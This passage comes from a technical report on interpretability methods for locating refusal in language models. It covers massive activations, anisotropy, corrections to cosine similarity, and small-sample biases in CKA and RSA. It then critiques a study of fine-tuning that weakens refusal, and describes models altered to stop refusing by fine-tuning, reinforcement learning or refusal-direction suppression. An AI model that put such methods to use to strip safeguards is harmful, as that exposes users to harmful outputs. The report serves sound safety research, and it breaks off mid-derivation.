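Larger models have a more extreme kind of outlier. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found single values thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. They define a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in one layer of that model met this definition. These massive activations always fell in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first period or line break.

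Unlike the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet, these values are essential to the model. Setting the four to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages left accuracy unchanged. They work as constants and contain almost no information about the text.

Massive activations are also easy to confuse with outlier dimensions. A massive activation occurs at a few tokens, whereas an outlier dimension is large at many of them. Using an established definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were dimensions where massive activations occurred. A profile taken at the last token often avoids massive activations but is still affected by outlier dimensions. Averaging the activations over all tokens includes both. Some models also have massive activations at punctuation and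 line breaks later in the text, so a researcher should check the template's last token before assuming that it has none.

Massive activations change abruptly with depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how one or two early attention or feed-forward sublayers write the extreme values into the residual stream, the middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and one or more late sublayers add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the values rise in layer 7 and fall in layers 35 and 36. At an affected token, $M$ would jump at layer 7 and collapse at the end, so the cosine gap would suddenly narrow and later widen for reasons unrelated to harm.

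Papers from 2026 agree that massive activations start abruptly, but the cause is not yet settled. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the start to one layer and finds that the affected activations then keep a stable direction and so vary less. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block triggers the massive activations when its value passes a threshold.

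Models differ in how much they depend on these values, even within a family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero in many models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 7 to more than 18,000 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 8 to 102 in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 6.4 to 7.1 in Gemma-2-9B. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. In some Gemma-3 models, the values exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. Code that uses this format turns them into infinity, which makes any cosine computed from those activations meaningless.

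Outlier dimensions also still occur at ordinary tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found that 14 of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of the 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B were more than 15 times as large as the median coordinate in at least one layer.

### Whether anisotropy is inherent to self-attention

Researchers disagree about why activations share a direction. An early explanation was that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens away from the current prediction, so they drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that rare tokens can't be the full explanation, because they also found anisotropy in models that read single characters or bytes and in models for speech and images. Even an untrained transformer layer made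 its inputs slightly more alike. They suggest that attention itself tends to produce a shared direction. To concentrate on a few tokens, attention needs large dot products between the vectors it compares, and a drift in a common direction is one way to produce them.

However, two of the image transformers in that study had little or no anisotropy. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the final activations of the large Pythia models are spread evenly around the origin, and attribute this to the normalization step after the last layer. Anisotropy also doesn't seem to require self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, an architecture without self-attention, on ten unrelated sentences. Its internal memory states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, but its averaged outputs had only 0.453. The degree of anisotropy therefore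 depends on which part of a model a researcher records.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) connects anisotropy to training. In the paper's experiments, training changes a model mostly along a few directions that its activations already favor. The paper also reviews arguments that some anisotropy is useful. For example, a model that sorts its inputs into clusters can't also spread them evenly in all directions, and a model that separates harmful from harmless requests has at least two clusters.

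Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates rather than the whole space. This is compatible with Godey's explanation, which concerns why the shared vector exists rather than where it lies. The formula for the difference in cosines contains only the shared vector's squared length $M$, so a vector spread over 4,000 coordinates distorts the profile as much as one of the same length concentrated in three. The location matters for the remedy, since deleting three coordinates helps only if the shared vector lies in them. The cause matters less to someone measuring refusal, because they can measure anisotropy directly in their model.

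### Corrections and their assumptions

The simplest check for a dominant shared direction is to compute the cosine similarity of unrelated prompts at every layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does this with 10,000 random pairs, and also divides the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. Both numbers are near 1 when a shared direction dominates. In the example with $M=400$, they are 0.94 and 0.97.

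*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports random baselines above 0.90 in several Qwen-family models and subtracts the baseline for each model and layer. Subtraction makes a single cosine easier to interpret, but the baseline cancels when two cosines are compared, so the difference in the example would still be 0.019. Dividing this difference by one minus the baseline, a normalization the paper also describes, restores the 0.333 that the formula gives without a shared vector.

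**Centering** subtracts an average activation from every activation before taking cosines. This works as intended only if the average contains just what all prompts share, which depends on the prompts used to compute it. If the average comes from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it is close to $c$, and the difference in pairwise cosines returns to 0.333. If it comes from the harmless prompts alone, it is $c-d$, and subtracting it leaves only noise in each harmless activation. The cosine between a harmless activation and any other, harmless or harmful, is then zero on average, so the difference in pairwise cosines is zero in every layer, however strong the harm signal.

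Centering also makes the cosine between the two sets' average representations uninformative if the subtracted average comes from those same sets. When the sets are equally large, subtracting their overall average leaves two set averages that are exact opposites, so their cosine is −1 at every layer, even if the researcher assigned the prompts to the sets at random. A separate collection of ordinary prompts in the same chat template is a better source for the average.

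**Standardizing** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting cosines matched human judgments of word similarity, and standardizing did best. Centering alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary too much. But standardizing assumes that a high-variance coordinate deserves no more weight than any other. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tested this by measuring the share of variation in activations that depends on the current token. At the input of GPT-2, standardizing raised that share from 40% to 90%. In layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the share from 52% to 32%, because the high-variance coordinates there help distinguish tokens. Separating harmful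 from harmless prompts also gives a coordinate a large variance, so standardizing on the contrast sets shrinks it.

**Whitening** goes further and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, not only along individual coordinates. This treats all directions as equally important, so it amplifies directions that contain only noise. Suppose harm lies along one direction, with values of +2 and −2 and a noise variance of 1, and 50 other directions each have a noise variance of 0.01. Whitening reduces the difference in cosines from 1.45 to 0.03.

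A small sample makes this much worse. If the activations have more coordinates than there are prompts, and no prompt's activation is redundant, whitening makes the angle between every pair of prompts the same. With 200 prompts, every pair has a cosine of −1/199, regardless of which sets the two prompts come from, so the profile is flat across layers. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the variation from a much larger collection or by whitening only partially, but partial whitening makes the result depend on the degree of whitening.

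**Dropping** removes the outlier dimensions, or the directions along which activations vary most (the top principal components). This assumes they contain nothing of interest. Timkey and van Schijndel found the outcome depends heavily on how many components they removed. In RoBERTa's final layer, removing one component worked better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's final layer no number gave a significant improvement. Refusal research has an additional problem, because the prompts in a contrast set are chosen to differ in harm. In the example, $d$ is the direction along which the prompts vary most once the average is subtracted, so removing the top component would delete the harm signal and leave the noise.

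A coordinate that looks like a nuisance may also affect the model's performance. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models predicted text less well when their three largest coordinates were held at zero or at their median throughout the network, although the test used only eight sequences. That alone doesn't show that the coordinates belong in a similarity score, because a model may need a coordinate even if its value doesn't distinguish one prompt from another. LLaMA2-7B, for example, needs its massive activations but works equally well when they are constant. A more relevant test is to replace a coordinate with its average inside the model and count refusals. If the count changes, the coordinate's variation affects refusal, and dropping it from the similarity score would remove part of what the researcher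 wants to measure.

With so many corrections available, a researcher can easily find one that produces an attractive profile across layers. A peak is much more credible if it appears at the same layers with raw cosines, with cosines centered using the mean of separate prompts, and with Euclidean distance than if it needs a particular correction. Euclidean distance grows when all activations grow, so the researcher should divide it by the typical distance between harmless prompts at the same layer.

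### Length, and averaging over tokens

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of each activation. This has a limited effect because the model rescales activations before each attention or feed-forward sublayer, so a long activation and a short one with the same direction give the sublayer nearly the same input. Length still matters indirectly, since an update of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

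In an informal experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a base model with 24 layers, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99 until layer 23, while the Euclidean distance between them peaked at layer 15, at about 42. The harmless activations were longer and more spread out until the last layers. Because the model was never trained to refuse, these results don't show that refusal depends on the length of an activation instead of its direction.

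The experiment averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt, so a difference in prompt length may be a simpler explanation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports massive activations of around 3,000 in its models, one of which was a Pythia model. A value of 3,000 at the first token contributes 300 to an average over 10 tokens and 273 to an average over 11. If the harmless prompts were one token shorter, their average vectors would be longer than those of the harmful prompts, about 27 away from them and in almost the same direction. The averages for shorter prompts would also be more spread out, because one extra token changes a short average more than a long one. The cosine similarity would fall only near the last layer, where models cancel their massive activations. Checking the prompt lengths, or leaving the first token out of the average,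 would test this.

Averaging over tokens causes trouble even without massive activations. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that averaging leaves the shared vector intact while the noise partly cancels, so longer texts look more alike. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}$$

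where $\rho$ is the squared length of one token's noise divided by that of the shared vector. With $\rho=1$, two harmless prompts of 5 tokens each have a cosine of 0.83, while a harmless prompt of 5 tokens and a harmful one of 20 have a cosine of 0.89. The mixed pair looks more alike, and harm plays no part in it. In four code models, Mitra and Kumar found that the ratio of text lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close other programming languages appeared to be to Python. The formula treats tokens as independent, which real tokens are not. Studies that use only the last token, as most refusal studies do, avoid this effect.

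### The high similarities in Gemma-2-27B

*COSMIC* suggests that the abnormally high similarity of harmful and harmless prompts in Gemma-2-27B-IT may make a good refusal direction extremely hard to extract. If a large shared vector causes the similarity, there is little reason to expect this difficulty, because the vector cancels out of the difference-in-means direction. The high similarity could also mean that the harm signal is weak in this model. If unrelated harmless prompts are as similar to one another as harmful prompts are to harmless ones, the shared vector is the likely cause.

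The paper's results somewhat favor the shared vector. The simpler way of applying a direction failed on this model, but affine concept editing made it refuse 76% of harmless prompts, so a usable direction exists. The reverse test, removing the direction, is harder to interpret. A results table shows the model answering 53% of harmful prompts after removal, but according to the paper's discussion of limitations, removal failed on this model.

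A shared vector could also explain why the two methods differ. In the derivation, $c$ and $d$ were at right angles. If $c$ instead has length 20 and contributes 4 along the refusal direction, harmless prompts average 2 along that direction and harmful ones average 6. The simpler method sets this component to 0 for every prompt, which is typical of neither set, while the affine method sets it to the harmless average of 2. The simpler method can push activations further from normal when the shared vector is longer. Gemma-2-27B-IT may also differ from the other models in other ways.

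Cosine similarity depends on the origin, although *COSMIC* justifies using it partly by saying that it works "without requiring an origin-dependent frame". The difference of 0.333 and the difference of 0.019 vary only in where the origin is placed. The origin also affects which layers are chosen. The 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts are least similar may be those with the strongest harm signal, or those where the shared vector is short compared with everything else.

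## Finding layers with CKA and RSA, and the biases of small samples

CKA subtracts the average activation before making comparisons, so the shared vector that distorts cosine similarity doesn't affect it. But CKA needs many more prompts than most refusal studies use. With too few, its score can be close to 1 even for unrelated activations.

### A ratio of CKA distances

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA to decide which layers to protect during fine-tuning. They studied how training chat models on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems can weaken refusal, even though the data contain nothing harmful. Training on 10,000 such examples raised the share of 300 harmful prompts that received harmful answers from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Similar training did not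 increase harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B.

To find the affected layers, they compared each layer with itself before and after training, on the same prompts. They did this separately for the 300 harmful prompts and for 300 everyday instructions, using the activation at the last token. One minus CKA gives a distance, and they divided one distance by the other:

$$r_\ell=\frac{1-\text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmful})}{1-\text{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmless})}$$

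A ratio above 1 means that training rearranged the representations of harmful prompts more than those of harmless ones. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the ratio peaked in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23. In the 7B model, which has 28 layers, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and fell below 1 from layer 21 on. Zhu's team calls the layers at each peak the safety-decision layers.

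Zhu's team checked their choice of layers with two classifiers at every layer. The first distinguished harmful from harmless prompts and was about 98% accurate both before and after the training. The second predicted whether the model would refuse or fulfill a harmful prompt. Before training, it did better than always guessing the more common response in the chosen layers, but after training it did no better at any layer. They conclude that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer uses this distinction when it responds.

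The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Before training, the 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" is right more than 90% of the time. The refusal classifier first beat this baseline at layer 18, with an accuracy of 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. The fine-tuned model still gave no harmful answer to about 80% of the harmful prompts, so it had not completely stopped acting on harm. The harm classifier may also have relied partly on wording, since its two prompt sets came from different datasets.

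### Where training changed the activations

The ratio compares two versions of a model, so it can show where training changed the activations, which may not be where the model computes refusal. A layer that computes refusal the same way before and after training would add nothing to the ratio, while a layer that only receives altered input would add to it.

Changes also accumulate in the residual stream. In the 3B model, the distance for harmful prompts was 0.001 at layer 0, 0.181 at layer 23 and 0.541 at layer 35. The ratio falls after its peak because the distance for harmless prompts grows proportionally faster, even though the distance for harmful prompts keeps growing too. A change that first appears at layer 12 can still be present at layer 23, so a peak at layer 23 doesn't show that layer 23's own weights changed in any important way.

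The ratio can exceed 1 even if training changes both sets by the same amount, because CKA measures change relative to how much the prompts already differ. Suppose the prompts in each set vary along one direction, and training adds a variance of 1 along an unrelated direction. If the harmful prompts start with a variance of 2 and the harmless ones with a variance of 3, the CKA distances are 0.106 and 0.051, and the ratio is 2.06. Prompts that all ask for something harmful may well vary less than everyday instructions.

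CKA also misses any change that all harmful prompts share, since centering removes it. This matters because Zhu's team later penalize movement along a single direction. They gave the model 520 harmful prompts, each followed once by a standard refusal and once by a compliant opening, and took the average difference between the two activations as the "safety direction". Displacement is how far training moves an activation along this direction, with negative values meaning away from refusal. In the 7B model, average displacement was −7 in layers 15 to 19, −15 in layers 20 to 23 and −104 in the last three layers. It was larger in the layers where the CKA ratio was below 1, but some of the increase must come from activations growing with depth.

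The penalty adds the squared displacement in the chosen layers to the training loss. Zhu's team tried it on several blocks of layers:

| Model | Penalized layers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | None, before fine-tuning | 10.0% |
| 3B | None, after fine-tuning | 20.3% |
| 3B | 20 to 26 (the peak) | 18.7% |
| 3B | 20 and 21 | 14.3% |
| 3B | 19 to 32 | 10.0% |
| 7B | None, before fine-tuning | 13.3% |
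| 7B | None, after fine-tuning | 25.3% |
| 7B | 15 to 19 (the peak) | 11.3% |
| 7B | 15 to 23 | 19.3% |

Protecting the peak was enough in the 7B model but hardly helped in the 3B model. There, the penalty brought displacement in layers 20 to 26 close to zero, but the average in layers 27 to 35 was −3.0, about the same as without a penalty. When Zhu's team penalized only layers 20 and 21, displacement in layers 22 to 26 grew to 2.8 times its previous size. They call this displacement compensation. It is expected in a residual stream, because a penalty at layer 26 does not stop layer 27 from writing the same change.

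However, the number of harmful answers does not closely follow displacement. In the 3B model, the two-layer penalty left more displacement in layers 27 to 35 than the seven-layer penalty (−5.4 against −3.0) but produced fewer harmful answers. The two-layer penalty also cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge from 58% to 46%, so the training may have damaged the model more generally. In the 7B model, extending the penalty to layer 23 halved the displacement in the last three layers, but harmful answers rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. All the training runs used the same random seed, so some of these differences could be chance.

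The penalty's effect on the 7B model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it repaired the refusal decision. After fine-tuning, this model wrote out its reasoning in 60% of its responses to harmful prompts, and 39% of those responses were harmful, compared with 4% of the others. The penalty reduced the share of responses with reasoning to 18%, but 42% of those were still harmful, so most of the improvement came from the model reasoning less often. The 3B model, by contrast, reasoned in every response, and its share of harmful responses fell from 42% to 10%.

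These experiments support using the ratio as a practical guide to where a penalty might help. They lack an obvious comparison for testing location, because every penalized block overlaps the peak. Penalizing five layers far from the peak would show whether the choice of layers mattered. Even a clear difference would not show which weights are responsible, because penalizing the activations at layer 15 also constrains the updates of all the layers that feed into it.

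### Why unrelated activations can score 0.98

The usual CKA formula has a bias that depends on the number of prompts and the number of coordinates. Suppose the activations for $n$ prompts at two layers are independent random numbers, so the layers have nothing in common. Each activation has $p$ coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1.

The diagonal of each layer's Gram matrix holds the dot product of each prompt with itself, which is close to $p$. The other entries are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of $\sqrt{p}$. With $p = 4{,}096$ coordinates, the diagonal entries are about 4,096 and the others are about 64 in size.

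CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Away from the diagonal the products mostly cancel, but the $n$ products on the diagonal are all about $p^2$. The denominator contains the same diagonal terms plus about $n^2$ squared off-diagonal terms of size $p$, which cannot cancel. The result is

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{1}{1+n/p}$$

With 4,096 coordinates, two unrelated layers score 0.98 on 100 prompts, 0.93 on 300, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, discuss a slightly more exact version of the formula with $n+1$ in place of $n$.

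The four invented prompts from earlier in the report show the same effect. The CKA between the early and late layers was 0.47 for these prompts, although one layer mostly separated them by topic and the other mostly by harmfulness. The sum that produced this score was 128, and 100 of that came from the diagonal.

Real activations are less extreme than random numbers because they vary much more in some directions than in others. A common measure of this is the participation ratio

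$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals $p$ if all directions vary equally and is close to 1 if a single direction dominates, so it acts as an effective number of dimensions. The same derivation then gives $1/(1+n/\gamma)$ for two unrelated layers that share the value $\gamma$. With 100 prompts and an effective dimension of 20, unrelated layers score about 0.17, however many coordinates the model has.

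Zhu and colleagues used 300 prompts, and their 3B model has 2,048 coordinates. Unrelated random activations of that size would score 0.87, but the model's score for harmful prompts at layer 35 was 0.459. Since the bias should keep the score from falling much below the value for unrelated activations with the same effective dimension, the effective dimension at that layer is probably no more than about 250. The 0.98 figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical error for language models. A researcher can compute $\gamma$ at each layer from the activations already collected, although a small sample tends to underestimate it.

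### Corrected estimators and their limits

The standard correction sets each prompt's dot product with itself to zero and adjusts the centering step to match. Murphy and colleagues call the result debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. Negative values indicate noise or weak disagreement between the layers. For the four invented prompts, debiased CKA is −0.04 instead of 0.47.

Murphy's team tested the correction on random matrices with 1,024 rows, increasing the number of columns in one of them from 10 to 250,000. Plain CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The team then compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. With one recording method, plain CKA was the same after the team shuffled the brain responses, so the score did not depend on which response belonged to which picture. Debiased CKA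 was zero for all the shuffled data and slightly positive for the unshuffled data from the other recording method.

Refusal researchers can run this check just as easily by shuffling the order of the prompts in one of the two matrices and computing CKA again. If the score hardly drops, it is little evidence of how the layers treat particular prompts.

Removing the diagonal corrects for a small number of prompts, but a further bias arises when a researcher records only some of a system's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that debiased CKA is then too low. If the two systems have effective dimensions $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ and the researcher samples $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons, the expected score is roughly the true score times

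$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

Sampling 200 neurons from each of two perfectly aligned systems with an effective dimension of 300 gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but usually not for language models, where a researcher can record every coordinate of the residual stream. It would matter in a study that kept only a few hundred neurons or features per layer and treated them as representative of the rest. Chun and colleagues also give an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling, but report that a small bias remains.

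That remaining bias is unavoidable, as Xiong and colleagues proved in November 2026. Their proof compares two systems that respond to the same inputs. All the neurons in one system respond in the same way. In the other, each neuron responds like that with probability $q$ and in an unrelated way otherwise. The true CKA is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{2q^2-2q+1}}$$

Suppose a researcher samples $N$ neurons from the mixed system and applies any estimator. The probability of drawing a given number of matching neurons is a polynomial in $q$, so the estimator's average is too. The true value is not a polynomial, because it has a square root in its denominator, so the two cannot be equal over any range of $q$. The proof covers sampled neurons, but a similar argument should apply to sampled prompts, because the average is again a polynomial in the proportions of different kinds of prompts.

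The bias that remains after correction can be tiny, so it is no reason to prefer the plain formula. Xiong's team also study an unnormalized variant of CKA, which measures the squared distance between two centered Gram matrices and does have an unbiased estimator. The estimator's error shrinks as prompts and neurons are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But the distance grows when activations grow, as they do with depth, so a late peak in a layer profile could reflect scale alone.

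Linear CKA also varies from sample to sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that linear CKA was stable across repeated samples of 10,000 images. Three hundred prompts may be enough when the effective dimension is low, but a study should test this by recomputing the profile on random halves of its prompts. Sampling prompts with replacement is less suitable for plain CKA, because a repeated prompt creates off-diagonal entries that behave like the diagonal.

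### The ratio with an uncorrected estimator

Zhu and colleagues used the plain formula. One might expect the bias to cancel when they divide one distance by another, since both come from 300 prompts and the same number of coordinates. It does cancel if the harmful and harmless prompts have the same effective dimension. If training leaves the total variance and effective dimension of a set roughly unchanged, then

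$$\text{measured distance}\approx\text{true distance}\times\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

Suppose training changes both sets equally, but the effective dimension is 100 for the harmful prompts and 300 for the harmless ones. The measured distances are then 75% and 50% of the true ones, and their ratio is 1.5, which matches the highest value in the 7B model's peak. Nothing suggests that the effective dimensions differ by this much, but applying the debiased formula to the same activations would settle the question.

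Dividing by a small number causes a separate problem. These are some of the published values for the 3B model, with the difference between the two distances added:

| Layer | Distance, harmful | Distance, harmless | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 2.17 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 2.21 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 | −0.011 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.043 | 1.88 | 0.037 |
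| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 | 0.101 |
| 26 | 0.225 | 0.156 | 1.45 | 0.069 |
| 30 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 | 0.075 |
| 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 | 0.013 |

The ratio at layer 6 is nearly as high as at layer 23, but both of its distances are tiny. An error of 0.005 in each distance, in opposite directions, could move the ratio at layer 6 to between 1.2 and 4.8. At layer 23, errors of the same size would move it only to between 2.1 and 2.5. Zhu's team sensibly treat the high ratios in layers 2 to 11 as noise for this reason, but this means someone had to judge which peaks were real, and the ratio alone did not select the layers.

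The early layers are harder to dismiss in the 7B model than in the 3B model because the harmful prompts' distances there are larger. At layers 5, 6, 9 and 10, the 7B model's ratio is between 1.31 and 1.33, higher than the 1.25 at layer 19, which is part of the chosen peak. The harmful prompts' distances at these early layers are between 0.059 and 0.087, still well below the 0.233 at layer 19.

The difference between the distances avoids the problem of small denominators, and it is also largest at layer 23 in the 3B model. But it rises again around layers 30 to 32, and at layer 30 it is larger than at five of the seven layers in the original peak. These late layers were among those that Zhu's team had to add before the penalty worked. Because the difference tends to be larger wherever both distances are large, it makes sense to plot both the ratio and the difference, and to put more trust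 in layers that stand out in each.

### A few extreme prompts

CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, which can be a handful of prompts. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the points in a set move together. Start with two identical copies of the centered activations and, in one copy, move every prompt outside a subset $S$ by the same very large distance. If $S$ contains a fraction $\rho$ of the prompts, CKA between the two copies approaches

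$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of }S\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

We can apply this to the early layer of the invented example by moving the two harmful prompts further along the harm coordinate. Half of the prompts do not move, so the first factor is 1. The harmless prompts' average has a squared length of 1, the average squared length of all four prompts is 5, and $\gamma$ is 1.47. As the harmful prompts move further, CKA falls from 1 toward 0.24, but the same classifier would still separate them from the harmless prompts, by a wider margin than before.

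Moving a single prompt's activation can have an even larger effect. With 300 prompts and an effective dimension of 20, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches 0.015 as a typical prompt's activation is moved farther from the rest, although the other 299 are unchanged. CKA is already down to 0.71 when the moved activation is about eight times as far from the average as a typical one.

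Massive activations could produce outliers like this. If the last token of one prompt had a massive activation before fine-tuning but not afterwards, that prompt could determine the CKA distance for the whole layer. Outliers in either set of prompts can distort a ratio of two distances, since one among the harmless prompts lowers the ratio and one among the harmful prompts raises it.

Such a change may have little effect on what the model does. Davari and colleagues point out that a shift doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights don't read from the direction of the shift. In a language model, this is true only of moderate shifts, because a large shift would cause the rescaling before each attention and feed-forward part to shrink the prompt's other coordinates. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have much higher or lower CKA scores while keeping almost the same behavior.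 A low CKA score between two versions of a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer's function has changed.

The opposite error, in which CKA misses an important change, is also possible. Davari's team cite a 2021 study in which Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-variance components of the activations. CKA barely changed, even when classifiers trained on the remaining components became significantly less accurate. If refusal depends on a direction with little variance, training could destroy it without producing a peak in a CKA profile.

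A simple check for outliers is to leave out each prompt in turn and recompute the score. Dropping the top one or two principal components tests whether a dominant direction is responsible for the score, although that direction may be the harm signal itself.

### RSA and refusal

RSA with rank correlation avoids two of these problems. It compares distances between different prompts, so there is no diagonal to inflate the score. One extreme prompt among 300 affects only 299 of the 44,850 distances, and using ranks limits how much each of those can change the score.

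Even so, few refusal researchers have used it. One exception is *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026), which used both CKA and RSA at every layer to compare the original Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with altered versions that had almost completely stopped refusing. The alterations were of three kinds: training on examples of harmful answers, reinforcement learning, and suppression of a refusal direction in the weights.

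The models were about equally harmful, but their activations had changed from the original by very different amounts. In both families, training on examples changed activations the most. Reinforcement learning changed them the least, and mainly in later layers. Suppressing the refusal direction caused an intermediate change, which began in much earlier layers in Llama than in Qwen. Ranking the models' safety by similarity to the original would have put the reinforcement-learning models first, although they complied with nearly every request.

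When Kabir and Tiganj asked these models whether the same requests broke safety rules and should be refused, the models still answered much as the originals did. This fits the idea that recognizing harm is separate from refusing, and suggests that the similarity scores mostly reflected harm recognition, along with everything else about the prompts. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step explains the difference. Here the activations did differ, but the difference was only a small part of their overall arrangement.

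Neither the CKA nor the RSA comparison used information about which prompts the model refused. A test with hypothesis tables would include that information, and researchers already use such tables for other questions about language models. For instance, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) builds tables from linguistic features to track how a model's word representations develop during training.

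For refusal, the most useful comparison would be between a table based on harm and one based on the model's response. The first predicts a small distance between two harmful prompts, and the second predicts a small distance between two refused prompts. With ordinary contrast sets, the two tables are strongly correlated. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones, the correlation is 0.64, so a layer that matches one table will tend to match the other. If the harmful and harmless sets each contain equal numbers of refused and answered prompts, the correlation is close to zero.

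If the harm table fit best in the middle layers and the response table fit best later, the arrangement of prompts would have shifted from reflecting what they ask for to reflecting what the model is about to do. *HARC* gives some reason to expect this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in late layers. If both fits improved together across layers, the experiment would not support separate stages.

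Other tables could represent topic, length and grammatical form. Leaving them out can make a match misleading. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compared language models with people's choices in an odd-one-out task with words. BERT large had a correlation of 0.37 with those choices, and the study attributes such matches largely to a single property, how concrete or abstract the words are. A match between a layer and the harm table could likewise come from alarming vocabulary. One remedy is to fit all the tables to the distances at once and see how much the harm table still explains. Another is to change the prompts, which is the idea behind "Counterfactual RSA", a method in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) for testing which properties of the inputs an agreement depends on.

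Some existing prompt collections would suit such a test. Xu and colleagues varied the grammatical form of each message, so tables for message, form and response would differ for their prompts. Each matched set in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* contains two prompts refused for different reasons, which would distinguish a table for harm from a table for refusal. The paper also compares cosines between refusal prompts with cosines between controls, which is close to a hypothesis-table test but covers only pairs within each set.

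The response table would be better if it predicted small distances only between refused prompts, whereas a simple version also predicts equally small distances between answered ones. Refusals mostly start with the same few words, while a poem, a recipe and a piece of code start differently, so the last-token activations of answered prompts are probably far apart. The significance test should shuffle the labels of whole prompts, because the 299 distances that involve the same prompt are not independent, and treating them as separate observations would make almost any match look significant.

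A layer can contain information about refusal and still match the response table poorly. RSA measures how closely the layer's overall arrangement of messages follows a table, and a classifier can often read a property that accounts for very little of that arrangement. For example, a classifier could read grammatical form almost perfectly from the early layers in Xu's experiment, but a table for grammatical form might still fit those layers poorly if most of the distances between messages depended on their topics.

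## Why a difference in representations need not show where refusal is computed

Similarity scores can point to the wrong layer even if they measure exactly how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are at each layer, and even if there are plenty of prompts that differ only in harm. This is because the residual stream is a running total of what the layers add to it.

### A five-layer example

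Let $u_k$ be what layer $k$ adds to the last token's residual stream on harmful prompts, on average, minus what it adds on harmless ones:

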